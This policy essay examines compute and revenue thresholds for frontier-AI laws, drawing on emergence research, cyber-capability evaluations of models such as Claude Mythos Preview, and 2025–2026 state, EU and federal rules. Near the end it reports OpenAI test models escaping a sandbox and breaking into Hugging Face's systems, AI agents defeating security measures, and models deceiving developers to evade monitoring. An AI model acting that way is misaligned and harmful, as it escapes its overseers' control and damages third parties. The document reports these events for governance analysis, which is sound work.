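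A full training run of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model took about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the European threshold. Baherwani and colleagues say that their tasks were elementary and that they do not know whether the explanation holds for larger models and more sophisticated abilities. Planning a cyberattack may require many such patterns, or it may be hard for other reasons.

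### A sudden change in a very small model

Smaller networks can also change abruptly. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to write one character at a time, using about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare. They repeated the training with five random seeds and examined the words the model produced over 600 passes through the text.

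Between about the 230th and 250th passes, several measures changed together. The average length of correctly spelled words began to rise from about 1.5 characters to 2.5. The variety of misspelled fragments peaked and then fell sharply, and correct words became more evenly spread through the text. The usual loss curves were smooth and did not show the change.

This finding has limited relevance to large models. It adds to the evidence that a network's output can reorganise while its loss curve stays smooth, and that this can happen in small networks. But Hong and Hong varied training time and kept the size fixed, so they did not find a size at which an ability appears. They used one design and one small text, did not examine the network's internal workings, and acknowledged that larger models remained untested. Spelling "you" is also far simpler than finding a software flaw.

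### What should count as emergence

All these experiments look for sudden change, but suddenness alone would not satisfy Krakauer and colleagues, who want evidence of a new internal organisation that allows a simpler description of the network. They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- **Scaling:** adding more components produces a new organisation.
- **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly at some point, as water does when it freezes, and the new state needs a new description.
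- **Compression:** the system stores information in a shorter form and uses that form to work better.
- **Novel bases:** it discovers a new set of building blocks for representing regularities.
- **Generalisation:** what it learned from one task helps it with others.

They also question the comparison with freezing. Temperature is a single quantity, but the "scale" of a language model combines parameters and training text, both of which have complicated structures. Water molecules also organise themselves, whereas training adjusts each parameter of a network to produce a desired result. Better scores may show only that training has put more knowledge into the network.

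One of Krakauer and colleagues' more promising examples of emergence involves no increase in scale. Researchers trained a transformer on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, and it appeared to form an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues consider even this case unproven, because another study described the representation as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves.

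The attention experiments of 2026 partly meet their demand. They identify an internal change and show that inserting it brings out the ability, which a graph of test scores cannot do. But altering a handful of attention heads is a modest reorganisation. It is not clear that the change lets anyone describe the whole network more simply, or that it would help with very different tasks.

By contrast, the philosopher Vladimír Havlík argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) that emergence in these networks is real, and that disputes over metrics and loss thresholds miss the point. Each artificial neuron performs simple arithmetic, but an ability such as recognising cats belongs to the network as a whole, and nobody can derive it from the behaviour of the separate neurons. In his view, the only way to find out what a network can do is to train it. He considers scale just one cause of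 emergence, alongside design, data, the learning process and the prompt.

Havlík's best evidence that size is not the only cause is "grokking", in which a network of fixed size first memorises its training examples and then, after a long period with no visible progress, suddenly becomes able to solve new ones. He also cites a finding that changing a single starting parameter by about one part in ten billion can affect the finished network as much as choosing all the starting parameters afresh. This sensitivity fits the differences between seeds that Zhao and colleagues found.

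His conclusion about prediction is too strong, however. Researchers can forecast an ability without deriving it from individual neurons. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's programming scores from much smaller models, and Snell and colleagues predicted the loss at which some abilities would appear. His definition also includes almost everything a neural network can do, harmless or dangerous, so a regulator can't use it to choose which models to examine. He does agree with Krakauer and colleagues that a steep curve on a graph of scores against size is not enough to establish emergence.

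### Trends in software and cyber abilities

Regulators need to know whether dangerous abilities in the leading models have grown steadily or in jumps. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, maintains the best long-term record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which covers software tasks. METR rates each task by how long it takes a human expert. It then runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, this was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

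Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity. METR later found similar trends in other fields, though at different levels. Time horizons were first estimated to double every seven months, and a 2026 update found faster growth since 2024.

This steady trend hides sharp differences between individual tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The average therefore tracks general progress well but is a poor way to predict when a model will master a particular dangerous task.

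Evaluators have used the same method for cyberattacks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested models alongside ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published its own estimates in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The last column of the table converts each doubling time into annual growth.

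| Estimate for cyber tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, made in November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, made in February 2026, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

AISI's two estimates are three months apart, but a one-year forecast based on the second gives tasks twice as long as one based on the first. A trend can look smooth in hindsight and still have been hard to predict. In spring 2026, two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both AISI trends. AISI said it was unclear whether this marked the start of a new, faster trend.

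The measured level also depends on how much computation a model may use during the test. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's February estimate limited models to 2.5 million tokens and required 80% reliability. In AISI's longer attack simulations, which allowed up to 100 million tokens, models kept making progress as they were given more tokens. Raising the token limit could therefore make an ability seem to appear suddenly in a model that already had it.

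### Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and described it as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. The case is the clearest recent test of whether a dangerous ability can appear abruptly.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that an early version of the model had a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises in breaking into computer systems, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran a harder test called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared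 with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

Counting completed attacks makes this look like a new ability, while counting steps makes it look like an improvement of about 40%. A rough calculation relates the two measures by assuming that every step is equally hard and that the first failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at each step 95.3% of the time then completes about 16 steps on average and finishes the attack 21% of the time. At 97.6%, it completes about 22 steps on average and finishes 46% of the time. The real steps vary in difficulty, and the actual completion rates were lower, at 0% and 30%. But halving the failure rate at each step can turn an attack that seldom succeeds into one that often does.

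One test is not enough to compare a new model with earlier progress. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 sets of cyber tests into a single index and found a linear trend since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview released to Glasswing participants was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. On the trend, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would have arrived around November 2026 rather than in April.

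This was a real advance, but earlier models could already attack software, and the surprise was mainly the timing. The change was sharpest in developing exploits, or turning known flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI notes that earlier models could rarely produce an exploit that let an attacker run any program on the target, while Mythos Preview often could.

It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded among 21 major organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so more searching may explain much of the rise. Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already used other AI tools. A security start-up reported that small open models could recognise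 several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate the model. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models had been too.

The tests have limits. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company. METR, which added an early version of Mythos Preview to its software series in May, warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The tests could miss a jump beyond that length because too few tasks are hard enough to show it.

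Much of the step seems to have happened during the development of a single model. Epoch AI found that an early checkpoint, or saved copy, of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, while the released version was far better. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer checkpoint, which AISI tested in May, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had never completed Cooling Tower. Checkpoints of one model presumably have the same number of parameters, so parameter count is unlikely to explain the difference.

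Mythos Preview is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size. The trends it exceeded all measure change over time, and over time models have had better algorithms, better data, more reasoning training and larger test budgets as well as more training compute. To show that an ability appears at a certain amount of compute, researchers would need a series of models that differed only in training compute, and no such series exists for the leading models. These cyber and software records also don't measure whether models can help with biological weapons.

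Other developers can also catch up quickly. AISI found that one open model, which anyone could download, performed about as well on cyber tests as leading models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Defenders therefore have only a short time to prepare, even when a jump first occurs in a closely guarded model.

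### What this means for the surprise argument

The argument for examining the largest models because they may have abilities that nobody predicted remains plausible, but its basis has changed. In the repeated experiments, greater size usually made success more likely, and sometimes made it possible, but did not guarantee it. The point at which an ability appeared also depended on the seed, the network's design, the training data and the length of training, so abilities do not appear at any particular number of FLOP.

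A model below a compute threshold may be the first to gain a dangerous ability. Suppose a training run just below the threshold has a 10% chance of producing the ability, and a much larger run has a 60% chance. If 20 developers each train one model of the smaller size, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one model gains the ability is 88%, which is higher than the larger run's 60%. Real developers share methods and data, so their results would not be fully independent, but the number of models just below the threshold would still affect the chance that one of them gains the ability.

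Safety tests therefore have to apply to individual models. One model's failure at a dangerous task is poor evidence that another of the same size would fail, or that the same model would still fail after further training. If AISI had stopped testing after the early version of Mythos Preview, it would have recorded no success on Cooling Tower.

Repeated small runs might also give some warning. If 5% of runs at a small size gain an ability, 50 runs have a 92% chance of producing at least one example. If each run used a hundredth of the planned model's compute, all 50 together would use half as much compute as the planned model. The method would work only if the small size were above the minimum the ability requires and someone already had a test for that ability.

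## 2025–2026: New laws combine compute with company size

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate the most advanced models. They reported in June 2025, and over the next thirteen months California, New York and Illinois adopted laws with the same two tests. A model counts as a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers of such models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The revenue test responds to the complaint that size rules burden small companies. It does not address Newsom's complaint that models below the compute threshold can also be dangerous.

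### The California report's four kinds of threshold

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, took no position on any particular bill. They sorted possible thresholds by what a regulator would measure:

- the developer, for example its number of employees or its revenue
- the cost of making the model, including training compute and money
- the model's own properties, such as how well it finds software flaws in tests
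- the model's impact, for example how many businesses use it

Their basic advice was to match the threshold to the rule's purpose. A law meant to spare start-ups can use revenue or headcount, while a law against the misuse of a dangerous ability can use test results.

Test results and user numbers come too late to trigger duties that apply during training. Some quantities also have no agreed method of measurement, or outsiders cannot check them. Bommasani and colleagues pointed to an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide whether it applied to them, and few showed any sign of complying.

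They advised against ordinary measures of company size, such as headcount or revenue. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have few employees for companies of their importance, and DeepSeek had shown that a small company can build a very influential model. A threshold based on these measures could also cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

They also advised against using training compute alone. They recognised its practical advantages, but repeated the main objections critics had raised in 2024 and added that reasoning at the time of use, distillation and synthetic data had made the problems worse. If lawmakers used compute at all, the group thought it might work best as a first filter that is easy to apply, as Heim and Koessler had also concluded. The group said lawmakers should be able to replace the measure itself as well as change the threshold.

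More than 60 people and organisations commented on a draft. Some defended compute thresholds as necessary and others wanted the group to reject them more firmly, but everyone who discussed them accepted that they had significant flaws.

### California's SB 53

Senator Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the bill's text in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations in pretraining and 3 × 10^25 in reasoning training therefore exceeds the threshold. The definition does not mention computation used to train a teacher model, generate synthetic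 data or answer prompts.

A company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet this test. On a natural reading, a start-up that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model does not qualify. The wording may also leave a gap when companies split the training. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another continues with 2 × 10^25, the model exceeds the threshold, but neither company has used that much compute.

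A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates prevents a rich company from escaping the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, on matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful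 human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

A large developer must also:

- publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks
- summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months

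These duties are much lighter than SB 1047's. SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and it lets them choose their own safety standards as long as they publish and follow them.

Opponents had also won changes before the bill passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it.

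Lawmakers also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell early and easily if the law applies to them, and whether outsiders can check. Bommasani and colleagues had proposed these practical tests. But the department can only make recommendations, and changing the threshold would require a new law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still listed which companies to cover among the decisions California faced.

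### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains that the original version relied on compute and its cost. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. It also covered some models distilled from a frontier model, which directly responded to one of the main weaknesses of compute thresholds.

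Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and a final, amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also removed the distillation rule. The final law is therefore closer to California's, but it no longer covers a small model simply because developers used a frontier model to train it.

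Illinois followed with its own law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as the first state law to require an independent audit of large developers every year. The table compares the three laws.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
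| Revenue threshold for heavier duties | More than $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Duties of all frontier developers | Report on each new model; incident reports | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Added duties of large developers | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments | Same, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs | Same, plus a disclosure statement, a fee and a yearly independent audit |
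| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

In all three states, a developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of a model's parameters counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer may not have to report the theft of a dangerous model as an incident under these laws.

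The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to run the law. A large developer cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement that identifies its main owners and contacts. The office can make rules and ask for further information. The Attorney General's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the duties of smaller ones are harder to enforce.

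The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which one chamber sent to the other, requires auditors to assess the company's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the law. An auditor could find full compliance without testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company, and the company must publish the report with appropriate redactions.

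The shared definitions reduce the cost of complying with several laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers offer their models throughout the country. But the shared definitions also exclude the same models from all three laws.

### The case for regulating developers

California's revenue test resembles an approach that Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan developed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Ball had criticised compute thresholds in 2024. He and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating large AI companies themselves, instead of waiting for a particular model to cross a threshold. The trigger could be a feature of the developer, such as its spending on AI research.

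Part of their argument is that some risks arise inside the developer. A company may use a powerful model in its own research for months before release, and an employee could steal the model or sabotage its training. These risks depend on how the company operates, so a rule applied to one finished model at a time can miss them. SB 53's reports on internal use address the same concern.

Using a company's research spending also avoids some of the accounting problems of training compute. Research spending includes failed experiments, synthetic data, teacher models and reasoning training, so a regulator does not have to decide which operations belong to which model. This approach fits the evidence from 2026, when total spending on compute was a good guide to which companies had the leading models.

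Revenue is a less suitable measure because it shows whether a company can afford to comply but reveals little about what its models can do. The table applies three tests to five invented companies.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Compute of largest model (FLOP) | 10^26 FLOP test alone | SB 53 | $500 million revenue test alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI company | $10 billion | 3 × 10^26 | Covered | All duties | Covered |
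| New, well-funded AI company | $20 million | 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Lighter duties | Not covered |
| Bank experimenting with AI | $20 billion | 10^22 | Not covered | No duties | Covered |
| Established AI company with an efficient model | $10 billion | 5 × 10^25 | Not covered | No duties | Covered |
| Small AI company with an efficient model | $20 million | 3 × 10^24 | Not covered | No duties | Not covered |

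Combining the tests exempts the bank, which meets one of Bommasani and colleagues' objections to measures of company size. It also spares the new company most of the paperwork, although that company's model may be as dangerous as the first company's. Heim and Koessler put the price of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, so investors could pay for such a model long before the company's annual revenue reached $500 million. SB 53 also uses the previous year's revenue, so the heavier duties would start a year late for a company that grew quickly.

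A test based on AI research spending would handle some of these cases better. It would probably exclude the bank and could include both the new company and the established company with an efficient model. It would still miss the small company in the last row, whose model took about as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. The main objection to any rule based on developer size is that it can miss companies like this one. The California legislature acknowledged the problem in SB 53, noting that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed.

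These laws, like those that use only a compute threshold, are also hard to enforce against foreign developers. New York's law applies to any frontier model operating in the state, wherever the company is based. But a state can do little about a company with no American offices or assets, especially after people have downloaded its model.

Defenders of developer-based rules can reply that new abilities usually appear first at the companies that spend most. If smaller developers' models gain the same abilities some months later, examining the leading companies gives everyone else a warning. This argument is weaker if a small company's model gains an ability first, or if that model is specialised, such as a model of protein sequences.

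### Europe's guidelines and the unchanged 10^25 threshold

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set out how to apply compute thresholds at several levels, but the European Union did not add a test of company size. The lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is an "indicative criterion" for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that the model must also be able to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. The threshold corresponds roughly to a model with one billion parameters trained on a large dataset, which would be about 17 trillion tokens by the 6ND rule.

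Adding a condition on the type of output partly answers Hooker's objection to using one threshold for every kind of model. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeds 10^23 FLOP, but it would probably not count as general-purpose because it works with protein sequences. The condition avoids treating a specialised model as a general one, but it also means that the rules for general-purpose models would not cover a dangerous biological tool.

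The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. If the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, the Commission presumes the change is significant, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The modifying company then takes on a provider's duties. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the European threshold for systemic risk, and very few companies that adapt the model would use close to that much compute.

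The one-third rule protects businesses that make small changes to a model, but it can miss important changes. DeepSeek's reasoning training for R1 used about a fifth as much compute as training V3. If another company had done the same work on V3, it would have stayed below the one-third threshold while making the model much better at mathematics. SB 1047's fine-tuning rule had a similar weakness.

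The threshold for presumed systemic risk is still 10^25 FLOP. In July 2026 the EU adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the AI Act and delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems. The National Law Review reports that the provisions on general-purpose models, including the systemic-risk duties, kept their original timetable. In April Bertuzzi had called the decision on whether to update the threshold an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market and stay predictable for companies.

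Europe and the United States now agree more about what developers should do than about which models the rules should cover. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks. All nine call for a safety framework, risk assessments, measures to reduce the risks and some public disclosure of the framework. But the European rules cover more models than any of the American state laws, and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights.

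### Federal proposals and the White House Accord

The Trump administration opposed separate state laws. In December 2025 the president ordered that a task force be set up to challenge them in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light-touch national law to replace state rules.

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes its frontier-model provisions as borrowing heavily from the state laws. The draft would require every frontier developer to publish reports on its models and to notify the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models, of critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo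 audits twice a year.

The draft's audits would go further than those in Illinois. CAISI would license the auditors, who would judge both whether the company had complied with the law and whether its framework and safeguards were adequate. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the authorities. These duties would expire after three years, and so would the draft's ban on state laws that specifically regulate AI development, unless Congress renewed it. The ban could displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release.

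Meanwhile, the administration had become more concerned about particular models. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, officials considered requiring a government review before the release of the most capable systems. The June order created only a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access to their models. CSIS reports that CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. On 12 June the government also used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

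The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, also applies to particular companies. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes it as a set of voluntary commitments and says the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

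An agreement with named companies avoids most of the arguments about proxies. Nobody has to count operations, and a company cannot avoid coverage by training a more efficient model. But the Accord applies only to companies that agree to it, so it cannot compel a new competitor or an unwilling foreign developer to join. Because the commitments are voluntary, it also gives the government less power over signatories than a statute would.

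### Why capability thresholds come second

A threshold based on what a model can do would answer Newsom's veto most directly, because it would cover a small model that could help make a weapon and leave out a large one that could not. Bommasani and colleagues called thresholds based on risk evaluations promising for this reason, and noted that outsiders can sometimes check a company's results by repeating a test. Outsiders may find training compute harder to check, because they need access to records of the computers the company used.

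If a law applies only to models with a dangerous ability, someone has to test a model to find out whether the law applies to it. Requiring every developer to run tests would impose the burden that the threshold was supposed to limit. Letting developers decide which models need testing invites the kind of evasion that occurred under New York's earlier AI law.

A capability threshold that applies only after a full set of tests may also come too late. A model's parameters need protection against theft as soon as they become valuable, which may be before training ends, and the developer may want to use the model internally before the tests are complete.

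Experts also disagree about which tests to trust. Bommasani and colleagues hoped that government institutes and the companies' own safety frameworks would help establish common methods. A fixed pass mark would be hard to write into law, because results in the 2026 cyber evaluations depended on how many tokens testers allowed and which version of a model they tested. A statute would have to specify the computing budget, the tools and the model version, and these would need updating as methods improved.

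The state laws therefore use capability thresholds at a later stage. They first use compute and revenue to identify large developers. Each must then define the capabilities it considers potentially catastrophic, test for them and explain what it will do if it finds them. This resembles the two-stage system Heim and Koessler recommended.

Because the second stage is left to the companies, two companies may set different thresholds for the same danger, and the state judges each by that company's own framework. A company that wants to relax its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need the state's approval. Competition could push companies towards weaker thresholds, although publication lets outsiders see and criticise the change.

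The second stage also cannot correct a mistake in the first. Unlike the European Commission, state agencies have no power under SB 53 or the RAISE Act to designate models below the threshold. Neither law covers a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if its developer discovers that it can carry out a serious cyberattack.

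## June–December 2026: Powerful models below the 10^26 line and the dispute over lowering it

About five months after California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic, one of the companies it regulates, proposed a compute threshold of 10^25, a tenth of the law's 10^26. Over the following months, an incident at OpenAI, a state review and a disclosure about Anthropic's own models drew more attention to the choice between the two thresholds. By December, California legislators had a bill to lower the threshold.

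### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June as advice to governments, mainly the US federal government. Its rules would apply to developers that build models taking more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Anthropic's financial conditions differ from SB 53's. California counts all revenue of a developer and its affiliates, while Anthropic would count only AI revenue, so a large bank with a small AI business would stay outside the rules even if it trained a big model. The spending condition, by contrast, would bring in a rich new company with hardly any customers.

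Unlike SB 53, Anthropic's proposal also has no lighter duties for smaller companies. Under SB 53, a start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations must publish a short report on it, however little the start-up earns. Under Anthropic's rules, the same start-up would have no duties until it passed one of the two money thresholds. The proposal is therefore more lenient than SB 53 toward small companies, although it is stricter about models.

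Anthropic gave little justification for the figure of 10^25 FLOP. It said the thresholds reflected its current understanding of what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model, but the framework does not link the figure to any particular ability. Anthropic thought the compute needed for a dangerous model might fall, in which case a threshold based on capabilities could make sense. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year, though it is unclear from the framework whether the agency could change the figure. The scope rules also include no method for counting training operations.

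The duties would be much heavier than California's. A covered developer would have to test its models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. It would also have to publish a risk report every six months, hire an independent evaluator and maintain a security programme. The government could block or deter the release of a dangerous model.

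Heim and Koessler had argued in 2024 that a measure as crude as compute should trigger only light duties, and that any further duties should depend on test results. Anthropic's framework mostly fits that advice. An agency could act if a risk assessment or an independent evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards, or if the developer had not carried out the required reviews properly, but it could not act on its own view that a model was dangerous.

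Test results would also limit when a developer had to publish a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and tests. A card would be required only if the model was materially more capable in one of the four areas than anything the developer had already released, or if the developer released it with materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. A company with a leading model could release a weaker one trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP without a new card, provided it kept similar safeguards.

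The six-monthly risk reports, by contrast, would cover every model the developer offers to outsiders, including those below 10^25 FLOP. However, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which announced the framework, states that the rules should apply only to models above that line. If legislators followed the framework's wording, the compute threshold would mainly determine which companies are covered, and an efficient small model from one of those companies would still receive some scrutiny.

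### Why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this to the state. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

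Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, also said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. He was speaking at a hearing on 10 August and appears to have meant the seriousness of the incident, not the models' training compute.

A developer must report only if the model counts as a frontier model and the event counts as a critical safety incident. The July incident did not meet the second condition, so a lower compute threshold would not by itself have required a report. The incident might not have met the first condition either, if the models used less than 10^26 operations.

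Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Senator Wiener thought Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047, although Wiener also told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, used the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53, so signing it would not have given California a lower compute line.

Anthropic's own definition of a reportable incident might not have covered the event either. Its framework lists four kinds:

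- someone steals a covered model's parameters or maliciously alters them
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

The first would be a real change, because under the state laws a theft counts only if it leads to death or injury. Only the last could plausibly apply to the July incident, and it excludes behaviour during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive it, so lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion applied. They could also argue about whether the models had deceived anyone.

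Even if the incident had been reported to the state, SB 53 would not have required the Office of Emergency Services to publish the report. The public learned of the incident because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. KQED notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have made such failures public, and that silence from the others is not evidence that they had none. Nobody therefore knows how many incidents would have been reported to the state under a broader definition.

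Pressure to change the law grew during August. OpenAI itself asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026). A week later, the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warned that a broad definition of a frontier model would burden relatively harmless models.

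### California's November review

Newsom responded in September with *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products and cases in which AI agents defeated companies' security measures. He asked a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, and the Government Operations Agency published the resulting review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The review's four outside advisers included Gillian Hadfield, who studies regulation at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office.

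*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the announcement from the Governor of California, sets out the main recommendations. The state would write minimum safety standards, which companies currently write for themselves, and independent testers would check compliance throughout training and use. Companies would report more kinds of incidents and prepare verified ways to shut down their models. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

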